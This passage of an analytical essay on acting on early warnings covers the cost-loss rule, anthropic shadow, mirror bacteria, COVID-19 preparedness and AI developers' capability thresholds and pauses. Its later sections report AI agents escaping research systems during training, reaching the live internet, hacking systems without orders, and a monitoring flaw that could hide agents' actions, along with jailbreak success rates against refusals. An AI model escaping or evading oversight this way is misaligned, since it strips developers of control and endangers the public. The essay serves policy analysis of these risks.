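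The usual reply is that some measures are worth taking under uncertainty. A simple rule shows which. Let E be the cost of controlling a technology early, including the benefits people give up, and L the cost of dealing with it late, including the harm done in the meantime. If p is the chance that the danger is real, early control is worthwhile when

p × L > E, or p > E / L

If late control costs 20 times as much as early control, the threshold is 5 per cent. An alarm straight from the scan above, at 4 per cent, falls just below it, while one that has passed a second check is well above it. If a measure costs only a hundredth of L, as a duty to report incidents might, the threshold is 1 per cent and the first alarm is enough to justify the measure. For irreversible harm, L is so large that even an expensive measure can be justified.

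Collingridge recommended choices that people can easily undo. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh give similar advice for AI systems whose effects might be widespread and hard to reverse. They want developers to test for dangerous capabilities before release and to keep the ability to take over from a system, restore an earlier version or shut it down.

One weakness of the rule is that supporters of almost any measure can call its cost small. An early regulation may also protect established companies from competitors or require a test that is obsolete within a year. Expiry dates help with these problems because supporters have to make the case again with newer evidence. But expiry dates also give opponents regular opportunities to end a good regulation before the danger is visible.

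### What a clean record is worth

People also discount a warning because the event has never happened. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that this can be a serious mistake for events that could have killed everyone. People can study only a past they survived, so the worst events are missing from their records.

Let P be the chance that a catastrophe occurs in some period, and Q the chance that humanity survives if it does. By Bayes' rule, the chance that people alive afterwards find the catastrophe in their past is

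PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

Dividing the true chance P by this figure gives what the paper calls the overconfidence parameter:

η = (1 − P + PQ) / Q

Ćirković and colleagues consider a huge volcanic eruption that has a 0.5 probability (P) of happening within a million years and a 0.1 probability (Q) of leaving survivors. Out of 1,000 Earths, 500 would have an eruption, and people would survive on 50 of those. People would also be alive on the 500 Earths without an eruption. Only 50 of the 550 inhabited Earths, or 1 in 11, would therefore have an eruption in their past. The true probability, 1 in 2, is 5.5 times as high, and this ratio is η. Because η grows without limit as Q approaches zero, Ćirković and colleagues conclude that historical records deserve no confidence as a guide to events that would certainly have ended humanity.

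The argument covers only hazards that could have destroyed humans or their ancestors, and whose rate is quite uncertain and estimated mostly from records on Earth. Asteroid impacts meet these conditions only partly, because astronomers can count the objects now in orbit.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the calculation behind the anthropic shadow but rejects the conclusion that survivors underestimate the risk of catastrophe. The calculation starts from a known probability of catastrophe, P, and works out what survivors would find in their past. Real observers know their past and want to estimate P. Their long survival is itself evidence that deadly events are rare, and Thomas shows that this cancels the bias.

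Survivors who look back over 11 periods and find one eruption may want to know whether the rate is 1 in 2 or 1 in 11 per period. If there were a million Earths at each rate, and the chance of surviving an eruption (Q) were still 0.1, about 540 of the high-rate Earths and 38,600 of the low-rate Earths would have exactly one eruption and people still alive. Someone who finds this record, and thought the two rates equally likely beforehand, should now think the low rate about 72 times as likely as the high one. Q reduces both groups tenfold, so it doesn't affect the comparison, and the observed frequency is still a fair guide to the rate.

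Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies the same record from a planet with no risk of extinction. The Martian would have existed whatever happened on Earth, so no anthropic shadow affects its evidence. Since the Martian and an observer on Earth know the same facts about eruptions, Thomas sees no reason for their estimates to differ. Tegmark and Bostrom's *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005) had tried to avoid the bias by estimating the rate of planet-destroying events from when habitable planets form. Thomas argues that this correction was also unnecessary.

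Rose (2024), in a forum post also titled *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, put the chance of eventually agreeing entirely with Thomas's paper at more than 80 per cent. In the comments, Lukas Finnveden showed that a small anthropic shadow can remain if there are several inhabited planets and people reason as though they were a random member of all observers. He did not think the effect could be large, or that people should reason that way. Another forum post, *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too*, starts from the same assumption about how people reason and reaches much the same result as Thomas. In its nuclear war example, the chance of extinction in the Cold War was either 99 per cent or 10 per cent, and both seemed equally likely at the start. People who survived should then put only 1.1 per cent on the higher figure.

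Thomas's argument looks sound, but it is less reassuring than it may seem. In the nuclear example, survival almost rules out 99 per cent because that figure is so extreme. If the alternatives had been 30 and 10 per cent, survivors should still give the higher one a 44 per cent probability. A record without catastrophe is much weaker evidence against moderate rates than against very high ones.

New technologies also have short records. Ten years without a catastrophe are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with an annual chance of up to 26 per cent, assuming the technology did not change during that time. The short record and the pace of change are better reasons than the anthropic shadow to distrust a history without catastrophe for AI or engineered pathogens.

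### Mirror life from 1992 to late 2026

Many of the molecules of life can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of hands, as Louis Pasteur showed in 1848. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. Chemists can make the opposite forms, and mirror life would be an organism made wholly of them. Immune systems, viruses and enzymes recognise molecules largely by shape, so they might not recognise such an organism.

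People had thought of the risk from mirror life, but for three decades hardly anyone examined it. Smith (2025), in *Opening remarks*, traces the concern to a 1992 letter in *Science*. Its writer wrote that mirror life "would have built-in immunity to attack from 'normal' life" and urged anyone who planned to create it to think this through first. *Wired* made a similar point in 2010. Yet both bioengineering scans left mirror life off their final lists, and several leading scientists considered making it a worthwhile long-term goal.

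In 2024 a working group of 38 researchers, including specialists in mirror molecules, synthetic cells, immunology, ecology and plant science, assessed the risks of mirror bacteria. They concluded that someone could plausibly make such bacteria within 10 to 30 years. The bacteria might cause lethal infections in many species and spread through the environment, because the predators that normally limit bacteria could not easily consume them. In December the group published a warning in *Science* and a 299-page technical report. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, several members had wanted to create mirror organisms until their own analysis changed their minds.

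The group recommended that nobody make mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence showed them to be safe, and that work on mirror molecules for medicine continue. Members thought the organisms would offer few benefits that the molecules could not. They also expected countermeasures to be inadequate after a release. According to the technical report, which Hanks quotes in an article for the news site The Debrief, one countermeasure, releasing mirror viruses that attack the bacteria, might shrink the bacterial population but would have little realistic prospect of preventing the harm. Mirror life is therefore an extreme case of Collingridge's dilemma, because late control might be impossible however much was spent.

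The case for concern about mirror bacteria rests on experiments with mirror molecules and on general biology, because nobody has ever observed a mirror organism. Fewer nutrients would suit mirror bacteria, but The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* explains that they could grow even on scarce food because they would have no natural predators, and that engineers could alter them to use more kinds of food. According to KZ24 News' Russian-language article *Опасность зеркальной жизни* (2026), British scientific advisers noted that a mirror structure might help bacteria evade immunity but also hinder some of the ways they infect cells.

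Scientists met to discuss the warning in Paris and Manchester in 2025, and the US National Academies held a workshop on 29 September of that year. These meetings were not fully independent of the original group, which convenes meetings through the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund. National Academies staff organised the workshop at the fund's request, and Smith gave the opening remarks on its behalf. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records what speakers said and does not state a consensus, but open disagreement about the central recommendation is scarce. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) takes its title from a 2025 remark by John Glass, a synthetic biologist who co-chaired the working group and said that nearly everyone agreed.

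In 2026 the discussion moved from whether to prevent mirror life to how to prevent it. The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers issued a warning, according to KZ24 News, and a conference met in Singapore on 28 September. On 31 July RAND published *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), a strategy for stopping anyone, anywhere, from creating it. It advises American policymakers to start at once on whatever takes longest, such as legislation and treaties, and to expect little from countermeasures. This applies the low-regret argument, since drafting a treaty costs little and takes years.

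As of late 2026, mirror life remains hypothetical. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* describes it as not technically feasible and reports that some scientists put it more than ten years away. The group behind the warning does not believe that anyone is trying to make mirror bacteria. The Straits Times still calls for global rules and for checks on orders of synthetic DNA and RNA, which suggests that much of the preparation has yet to be done.

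The warning about mirror life is probably the best recent example of an early warning, with perhaps a decade or more of notice and no industry to dismantle. It still took a long time to arrive, because experts on mirror molecules had not studied the question together with experts on immunity and ecology.

### COVID-19 from 2018 to 2020

Nobody could fairly call the COVID-19 pandemic unimagined.

| Date | Event |
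|---|---|
| February 2018 | The World Health Organization adds "Disease X", an unknown pathogen that could cause a serious epidemic, to its research priorities |
| September 2019 | The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, which the organisation and the World Bank set up, warns that a respiratory pandemic could kill 50 to 80 million people |
| October 2019 | An exercise in New York, Event 201, simulates a pandemic of a new coronavirus |
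| 31 December 2019 | Health authorities in Wuhan announce a cluster of pneumonia cases |
| 11 January 2020 | Chinese scientists release the genome of the virus |
| 30 January 2020 | The World Health Organization declares an international emergency |
| 11 March 2020 | The organisation calls the outbreak a pandemic |

Pandemic forecasts were right in general but gave no date. Influenza pandemics began in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, a rate of roughly 4 per cent a year. A forecast for any particular year would therefore usually be wrong. Over ten years, though, the chance is about one in three, which is ample reason to stockpile masks. The US government handed out tens of millions of respirator masks from its national stockpile in the 2009 pandemic and, although officials believed in the risk, largely failed to pay for replacements.

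Governments can also prepare for the wrong risk. The United Kingdom had planned in detail for influenza, and in 2024 the official Covid-19 inquiry concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The plans assumed a flu-like disease and put little emphasis on mass testing, contact tracing or stopping transmission.

In October 2019, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries on their readiness for epidemics. The United States ranked first and the United Kingdom second. Both then had high death rates from COVID-19, while New Zealand, ranked 35th, kept the virus out for most of two years. The COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators (2022), who compared 177 countries in *The Lancet*, found no meaningful association between such indices and rates of infection or the share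 of infected people who died. Trust in government and in other people better predicted low infection rates.

Supporters of the index have a partial answer. Ledesma and colleagues (2023) compared its scores with age-adjusted excess deaths and found that better-prepared countries did lose fewer people, with the United States as a glaring exception. Earlier comparisons had made rich countries look worse because they count deaths more completely and have older populations. The index probably did measure whether a country had laboratories, plans and legal powers, but it could not measure whether leaders would use them promptly or whether the public would cooperate. Nobody could check the scores against a severe pandemic beforehand, which is the usual problem with leading indicators of rare events.

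### Who pays for a warning

People who raise an alarm are often blamed if they turn out to be wrong, and they get little credit for being right. In 1976 an American army recruit died of swine influenza at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and the government vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came. The vaccine caused some cases of a paralysing illness, Guillain-Barré syndrome. David Sencer, the head of the Centers for Disease Control, had pressed for the programme and lost his job. His advice may well have been reasonable given what he knew, since officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, but people judged it by the outcome.

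People can also be punished for correct warnings. On 30 December 2019, Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, told colleagues in a private message about patients with a disease like SARS. Police reprimanded him four days later for spreading rumours, and he died of COVID-19 in February 2020. Doctors who saw the reprimand had good reason to keep quiet about the next cluster.

People who warn of a risk may get no credit if the warning works. If everyone follows the advice not to create mirror bacteria, nobody will find out whether they would have been dangerous, and critics could later call the campaign a false alarm. Scientists face a milder form of this disincentive. In a paper in Beard and Hobson's collection, the philosopher Adrian Currie argues that scientific incentives favour conservative work, while studying extreme risks requires exploring unlikely hypotheses.

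Secrecy makes warnings harder to check. The scientists who warned about mirror life were among those best placed to create it, but they had no product to sell and gave up little more than a research goal. AI developers, by contrast, hold most of the evidence about their own models and would lose revenue by publishing some of it. In several of the agent incidents of 2026, company staff knew before the public did. Outsiders are easy to dismiss when they raise a concern without that evidence, and insiders who have it may risk their careers by speaking up.

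In biology, a detailed description of a danger can also help someone cause it. In 2011 two research teams made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. An American advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the methods. Supporters of full publication argued that laboratories needed the details to recognise dangerous mutations in the wild. The board largely reversed its advice in March 2012 after seeing revised manuscripts, and both papers came out that year.

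The mirror-life group published at length, including on how feasible the bacteria are to make. This was easier to justify than publishing the ferret papers because the obstacles are large and would take years of expensive work to overcome. The group also needed thousands of chemists and funders to agree to stop, which a secret report could not achieve. *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) gives guidance to people who have to discuss the subject in public. For a method that a small laboratory could copy within months, it would probably be better to tell only the suppliers and governments able to respond, as the makers of the index of biological AI tools did. The drawback is that fewer people can check the claim, so fewer will believe it.

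### Which failures better tracking could cure

Suppose a scan catches 80 per cent of 5 real dangers, decision-makers believe a quarter of those it catches, and they prepare for half of the ones they believe. On average, they are then prepared for 0.5 of the 5. A perfect scan would raise that only to about 0.6, while doubling the share that decision-makers believe, or preparing for every danger they believe, would raise it to 1. Scanning is worth improving first only where it is the weakest step.

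New risks may be hardest to notice when the relevant knowledge is spread across separate fields. With few resources, panels could deliberately combine that knowledge and re-examine old ideas that nobody has followed up. Mirror life would have been a natural candidate at any time after 1992.

Tracking can also do much to reduce disbelief in warnings. If a scan wrongly flagged 2 per cent of harmless signals instead of 10, it would raise about 20 false alarms alongside its 4 real ones, and the chance that an alarm was real would rise from 4 to 17 per cent. Organisations could publish the outcomes of all their past warnings, so that readers knew how often to expect a false one. In AI, legal access to developers' evidence would let outsiders confirm or dismiss a concern. These measures would not protect people whose employer or government wants to stop them from giving a warning.

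Better tracking helps least with risks that people already recognize. By 2019, another pandemic forecast would have added almost nothing. South Korea acted because of an outbreak of its own. In 2015, MERS infected 186 people there and killed 38, and the government then changed the law so it could approve new diagnostic tests quickly in an emergency. In February 2020, South Korea was testing thousands of people a day while the United States was still struggling with a faulty test. Countries that had not been through such an outbreak had the same published warnings but mostly did not act on them. Countries may not get a smaller disaster to learn from before one caused by mirror life or by an AI system that permanently escapes its developers' control.

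## Turning warnings into decisions

Controlling a young technology early is worthwhile when the probability of harm exceeds the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting would avoid. Meteorologists call this the cost-loss rule, and a road authority can use it to decide whether to salt the roads. The same rule works for any warning about a catastrophe.

### Why severe risks justify acting on weak evidence

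Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion. The probability at which it becomes worthwhile falls as the loss grows.

| Loss the precaution would avoid | Act if the probability exceeds | Needless actions per useful one, at that probability |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | 50 per cent | 1 |
| $20 billion | 5 per cent | 19 |
| $1 trillion | 0.1 per cent | 999 |

An official who follows the last row will nearly always find the spending was unnecessary, but over the long run will lose no more than an official who waits for proof.

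The calculation assumes that the precaution prevents the whole trillion-dollar loss. If it would prevent only a fifth, the threshold rises from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent. A pause by a single AI developer may also be only partly effective, because its rivals can create much the same danger a few months later.

Weighing the cost of a precaution against the expected loss assumes that whoever pays for the precaution would bear the loss. Suppose a two-week pause costs a developer $500 million and would prevent a disaster costing the world $100 billion, of which the developer would bear $5 billion. The pause is worthwhile for the world if the probability of disaster is above 0.5 per cent, but for the developer only if it is above 10 per cent. At any probability in between, a developer that correctly calculates its shareholders' interests will not pause, even though pausing would be better for the world.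 This gap is the main economic argument for legal duties.

Finally, the rule leaves out the option to learn more before deciding. Suppose a $1 billion precaution would prevent a $100 billion loss that has a probability of 0.5 per cent. The expected loss is $500 million, less than the price of the precaution, so under the rule, doing nothing is better. But if a $50 million study could settle whether the danger is real, the expected cost of studying first and acting only if necessary is $55 million. That is by far the cheapest option, provided that the harm cannot happen during the study.

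### What makes a trigger

People deciding in the middle of a crisis tend to find reasons to delay, so some organisations decide beforehand by setting triggers. A trigger consists of an indicator, a threshold, an action to take when the indicator reaches that threshold, and an owner who must carry out the action.

Meningitis control in Africa has clear thresholds for action. Under World Health Organization guidance for the "meningitis belt", which runs from Senegal to Ethiopia, health officials count suspected cases in every district each week. In a district of more than 30,000 people, they are meant to investigate and prepare when weekly cases reach three per 100,000, and to begin mass vaccination at ten per 100,000. The organisation lowered the vaccination threshold from 15 to ten in 2014. It had some confidence in the change because epidemics recur there, so researchers can check how many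 cases earlier vaccination would have prevented.

A trigger can also be precise but poorly chosen. In 2017 the World Bank set up insurance to pay for outbreak response in poor countries once an outbreak met fixed conditions. For Ebola, the conditions included at least 20 deaths in a second country. The outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,000 people, but very few of them abroad, so the insurance paid nothing. It paid about $196 million for COVID-19, but only in April 2020, when the virus had already reached almost every country.

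### How a developer judges that a model has reached a level

AI developers have written the most elaborate triggers for responding to a catastrophic risk, in documents called safety frameworks or scaling policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records that sixteen companies promised at the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul to publish one, and four joined later. Twelve had published theirs by December 2025. Most of these frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability at which the company must have stronger safeguards in place.

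OpenAI's version, the Preparedness Framework, dates from December 2023 and has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines Critical for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severities in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

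On 6 August 2026 OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. It announced this the next day, paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, and continued testing. "Cannot rule out" is a sensible trigger for a severe risk because, under the cost-loss rule, a company should act at a probability far below the one that would convince it.

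OpenAI published its firm judgement on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen the material in training. Its staff therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Astra far outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tested it against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it built working attacks on both.

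A browser and an operating system are not obviously "many" critical systems, so OpenAI had to judge what these results implied about other critical systems, and it chose the more cautious reading. Another company with the same results could have defended the lower level, and under the framework no outsider can overrule either choice.

OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient and, two days after the designation, began releasing Astra in phases, at first only to businesses, as Semafor reported. It restricted the strongest hacking functions to a small group of testers, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) adds that the new safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round the model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden requests, against 59 per cent for Sol. If attempts were independent, someone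 who tried ten times with Astra would have about a 59 per cent chance of getting through at least once. Attempts are not really independent, and there are other layers of defence behind the refusals, but OpenAI did not state in its announcement how much leakage would have been too much.

Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons have the same structure. CB-1 covers significant help with known weapons for people with basic technical training, and CB-2 covers help with novel weapons whose harm could go far beyond past catastrophes. Both Anthropic and OpenAI placed their April 2026 models between the two. Teran adds that Anthropic described the remaining catastrophic biological risk as "very low but not negligible". SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, was unsure how well OpenAI's biological safeguards would withstand attempts to bypass them.

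In its June system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not crossed CB-2. Both statements can be true because CB-2 concerns help with new weapons, not known ones. Evaluators cannot safely test whether a model helps someone build a novel weapon, so they have to infer it from experts' opinions of the model's plans and from its performance on harmless tasks. Verdicts about higher capability levels therefore depend more on inference.

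Someone also has to be responsible for deciding whether a trigger has been met, because triggers are easier to miss when that responsibility is unclear. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks in July. OpenAI disputed the report. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), an internal Safety Advisory Group "may" review the company's determinations, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

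### Tests without a tolerable level of risk

Teran's experts complained that the field had built its tests before anyone settled how much risk is tolerable. By contrast, the US nuclear regulator aims for a chance of core damage below about 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year, so engineers can see at once whether a new estimate is acceptable.

An invented example shows how a government's risk tolerance could set a limit for a biological test. Suppose ten groups a year try to cause a pandemic, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. The annual risk is then 1 in 10,000. If the government will tolerate 2 in 10,000, a model may at most double the groups' chances. Hong and colleagues estimated a factor of about 1.3 for the three central tasks together in their laboratory trial, which would be within the limit, but a later model with a factor of three would exceed it.

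Developers can fairly object that nobody knows how many groups will try or how likely they are to succeed. Beginners in a laboratory are also a poor stand-in for a trained group. The frameworks set thresholds for what models can do because a company can test a capability but cannot observe a small annual probability. Such a threshold still implies a tolerance for risk, since whoever decides that a model may go on sale just below CB-2 accepts whatever risk remains there without writing it down.

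### Whether the triggers held

Under its original Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that promise before any model had triggered a pause.

Anthropic argued that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because a cautious company that falls behind loses its influence on safety. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that some safeguards, including a demanding standard for preventing theft of model weights, became recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic did not weaken the safeguards it already had. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old rule as a "binary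 trigger" and quotes a board member who preferred flexibility to "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

In terms of the cost-loss rule, Anthropic was arguing that pausing alone would avoid little of the loss. That may be true, but it was equally true in 2023, when the company made the promise, and a promise like this is meant to hold even when the reasons for breaking it become persuasive. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now regard every developer's voluntary pledges as worthless. By 8 July, Anthropic had revised the policy four more times.

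The pauses that followed in 2026 give a mixed picture.

| Decision | What prompted it | Was it a preset trigger? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI stops riskier research runs after the July breach, and later pauses reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks | Mainly the Hugging Face breach | No |
| OpenAI pauses some work on Astra, 7 August | Astra might be Critical | Yes |
| Anthropic halts outside hacking tests and pauses its riskier training environments for several weeks, summer | Incidents during tests | No |
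| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models, about 20 September to 1 October | A model's escape during training | No |
| OpenAI shelves the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests of whether the model stays within its authorised scope | A review against internal standards |
| Anthropic delays pretraining of its next model, November | Its chief executive's wish for a higher safety standard | No |

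Only the second decision clearly followed from a threshold written down beforehand, and even then the action was not fully specified. OpenAI's 2025 version of the framework called for a halt to further development of a Critical model until the company had defined adequate safeguards. OpenAI defined them in the weeks after the warning and paused only the work that did not meet them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold during this period. The run restarted on 28 August.

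The breach showed a more basic problem with the threshold. Astra, the first model OpenAI placed at Critical, took no part in the Hugging Face attack, so every model that did was officially below the level at which the strictest controls applied. OpenAI wrote in August that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) cites a source who credited the incident with a broader change in how AI companies think about scaling up safely.

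OpenAI then wrote a trigger with all four parts. Software monitors training runs and tests in which capable models use tools, and raises a highest-priority alert when it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If the safety, security and research teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, which suits a severe risk. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

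A month later, staff had to apply the rule to a real case. California says the 20 September run continued for two hours after OpenAI detected the escape. If so, staff missed their own deadline by about an hour and a half. OpenAI then paused much more than the rule required.

OpenAI also decided by itself when to resume training. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's account, in which teams of AI agents tried to break out of its research systems, found unknown software flaws and reached the live internet before staff closed the gaps. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had found other weaknesses in an earlier review, including one that could have kept hundreds of agents' actions from being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports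 that OpenAI told METR and Redwood it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this.

Alaga and Schuett's earlier *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposed a different approach to resumption. A developer whose model fails a set of tests pauses, other developers learn of the result and pause related work too, and all of them resume only when they meet specified safety conditions. This would remove the competitive penalty that Anthropic complained of, but it needs either an agreement among rivals, which competition law may forbid, or a government that can impose it.

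The last decision in the table complicates the argument that it is too expensive for one company to pause alone. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story of 30 November, reports a delay of at least six weeks, which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called substantial in a field where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The company's shares rose 15.9 per cent that day. Other news may have moved the price, and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that smaller research runs continued, but investors evidently did not treat the delay as a disaster.

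### How the WHO declares an emergency

Public health has used judgement-based triggers for longer. Under the International Health Regulations, the Director-General of the World Health Organization can declare a "public health emergency of international concern" after hearing a committee of experts. The event must be extraordinary, threaten other countries through international spread, and potentially require a coordinated response, but none of these conditions has a numerical threshold.

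The World Health Organization (WHO) declared eight international public health emergencies between 2009 and 2024, and critics have said several of the declarations came too late. Guinea reported Ebola in March 2014, but the WHO didn't declare an emergency until August, when nearly 1,000 people had died. In the later Congolese Ebola outbreak, the WHO's emergency committee first advised a declaration at its fourth meeting, in July 2019, almost a year after the outbreak began. The committee was divided over COVID-19 on 23 January 2020 and agreed to advise a declaration a week later. In 2022 the Director-General declared an emergency over mpox although most of the committee had advised against it.

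That last case is an argument for making one named person accountable for the decision, because a committee that must agree will usually wait for more evidence, while one person can act on a probability. The link between a declaration and government action is weaker. A declaration allows the Director-General to issue recommendations, but governments may ignore them, and most did little in February 2020.

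The meningitis threshold is easier to set because the disease is familiar, and easier to act on because vaccination is the obvious response. New pathogens and new AI models have no comparable record on which to base a threshold. Unlike health officials, however, AI developers can switch off the hazard themselves.

### From pledges to legal duties

A company can free itself from a voluntary safety commitment by rewriting its framework. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) observes that lawmakers increasingly build these frameworks into reporting requirements, which lets regulators check companies' commitments.

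California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties, and developers have had to register since November. Illinois has chosen outside audits. Auditors can discover that a company broke its own rules, which a published framework alone would not reveal, but they can do little about weak rules.

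The European Union has the strongest powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models, order a company to withdraw one, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $40 billion in revenue, the maximum is $1.2 billion. In the invented example of a pause that costs $500 million, California's fine would be one five-hundredth of what a developer saved by skipping the pause, while the maximum European fine would exceed the saving.

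Developers have adapted to the difference. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the models that fall under the EU law, while the company keeps the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, which may define catastrophic risk differently. A monitor tracking whether OpenAI has crossed a threshold now has to check which of the two documents sets it.

None of these laws fixes a capability level at which every developer must stop. Two proposals on 30 November came close. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for American legislation, including government or licensed testing, limits on AI self-improvement, and a ban on training or releasing models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. Hours later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI suggested shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, with companies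 proving their safeguards before passing each limit.

OpenAI would base its limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that outsiders cannot verify the values OpenAI has published, and that the company left open who would enforce the limits. Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson has warned against companies using safety to lobby for rules that keep competitors out. His warning is reasonable, but the proposals would also solve the problem that led Anthropic to abandon its pledge, since a legal limit applies to rivals too.

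Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh recommend setting thresholds in advance only for harms that could be widespread and hard to reverse. They prioritize prompt containment for frequent, fast-spreading harms and sustained monitoring for slow ones. Limiting thresholds this way would keep legal triggers few enough for regulators to enforce.

### The White House accord and the channel to Beijing

The American government has so far relied on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists the accord's four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to make sure problems are fixed. The accord has no enforcement mechanism, and President Trump called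 it "morally binding". In June, the administration had ordered a voluntary scheme for examining models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore start a month before there is an agreed minimum to audit against, which is the same problem experts raised about biological tests. The accord also names no capability level, so it gives companies no threshold for stopping.

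The United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents after their presidents met in September, and were due to talk again by November. The closest precedent is a 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of an accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. Each side wanted to keep the other from mistaking an accident for an attack. AI agents that break into foreign systems without orders could cause the same confusion.

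Such a channel lets governments share only what they know. In the five days between Hugging Face's disclosure of the July break-in and OpenAI's admission, an American official could not have told a foreign government whose agents were responsible. Most of American developers' duties to report incidents come from state law, and nobody has yet shown how quickly a report to California's government would reach the federal government, let alone China's.
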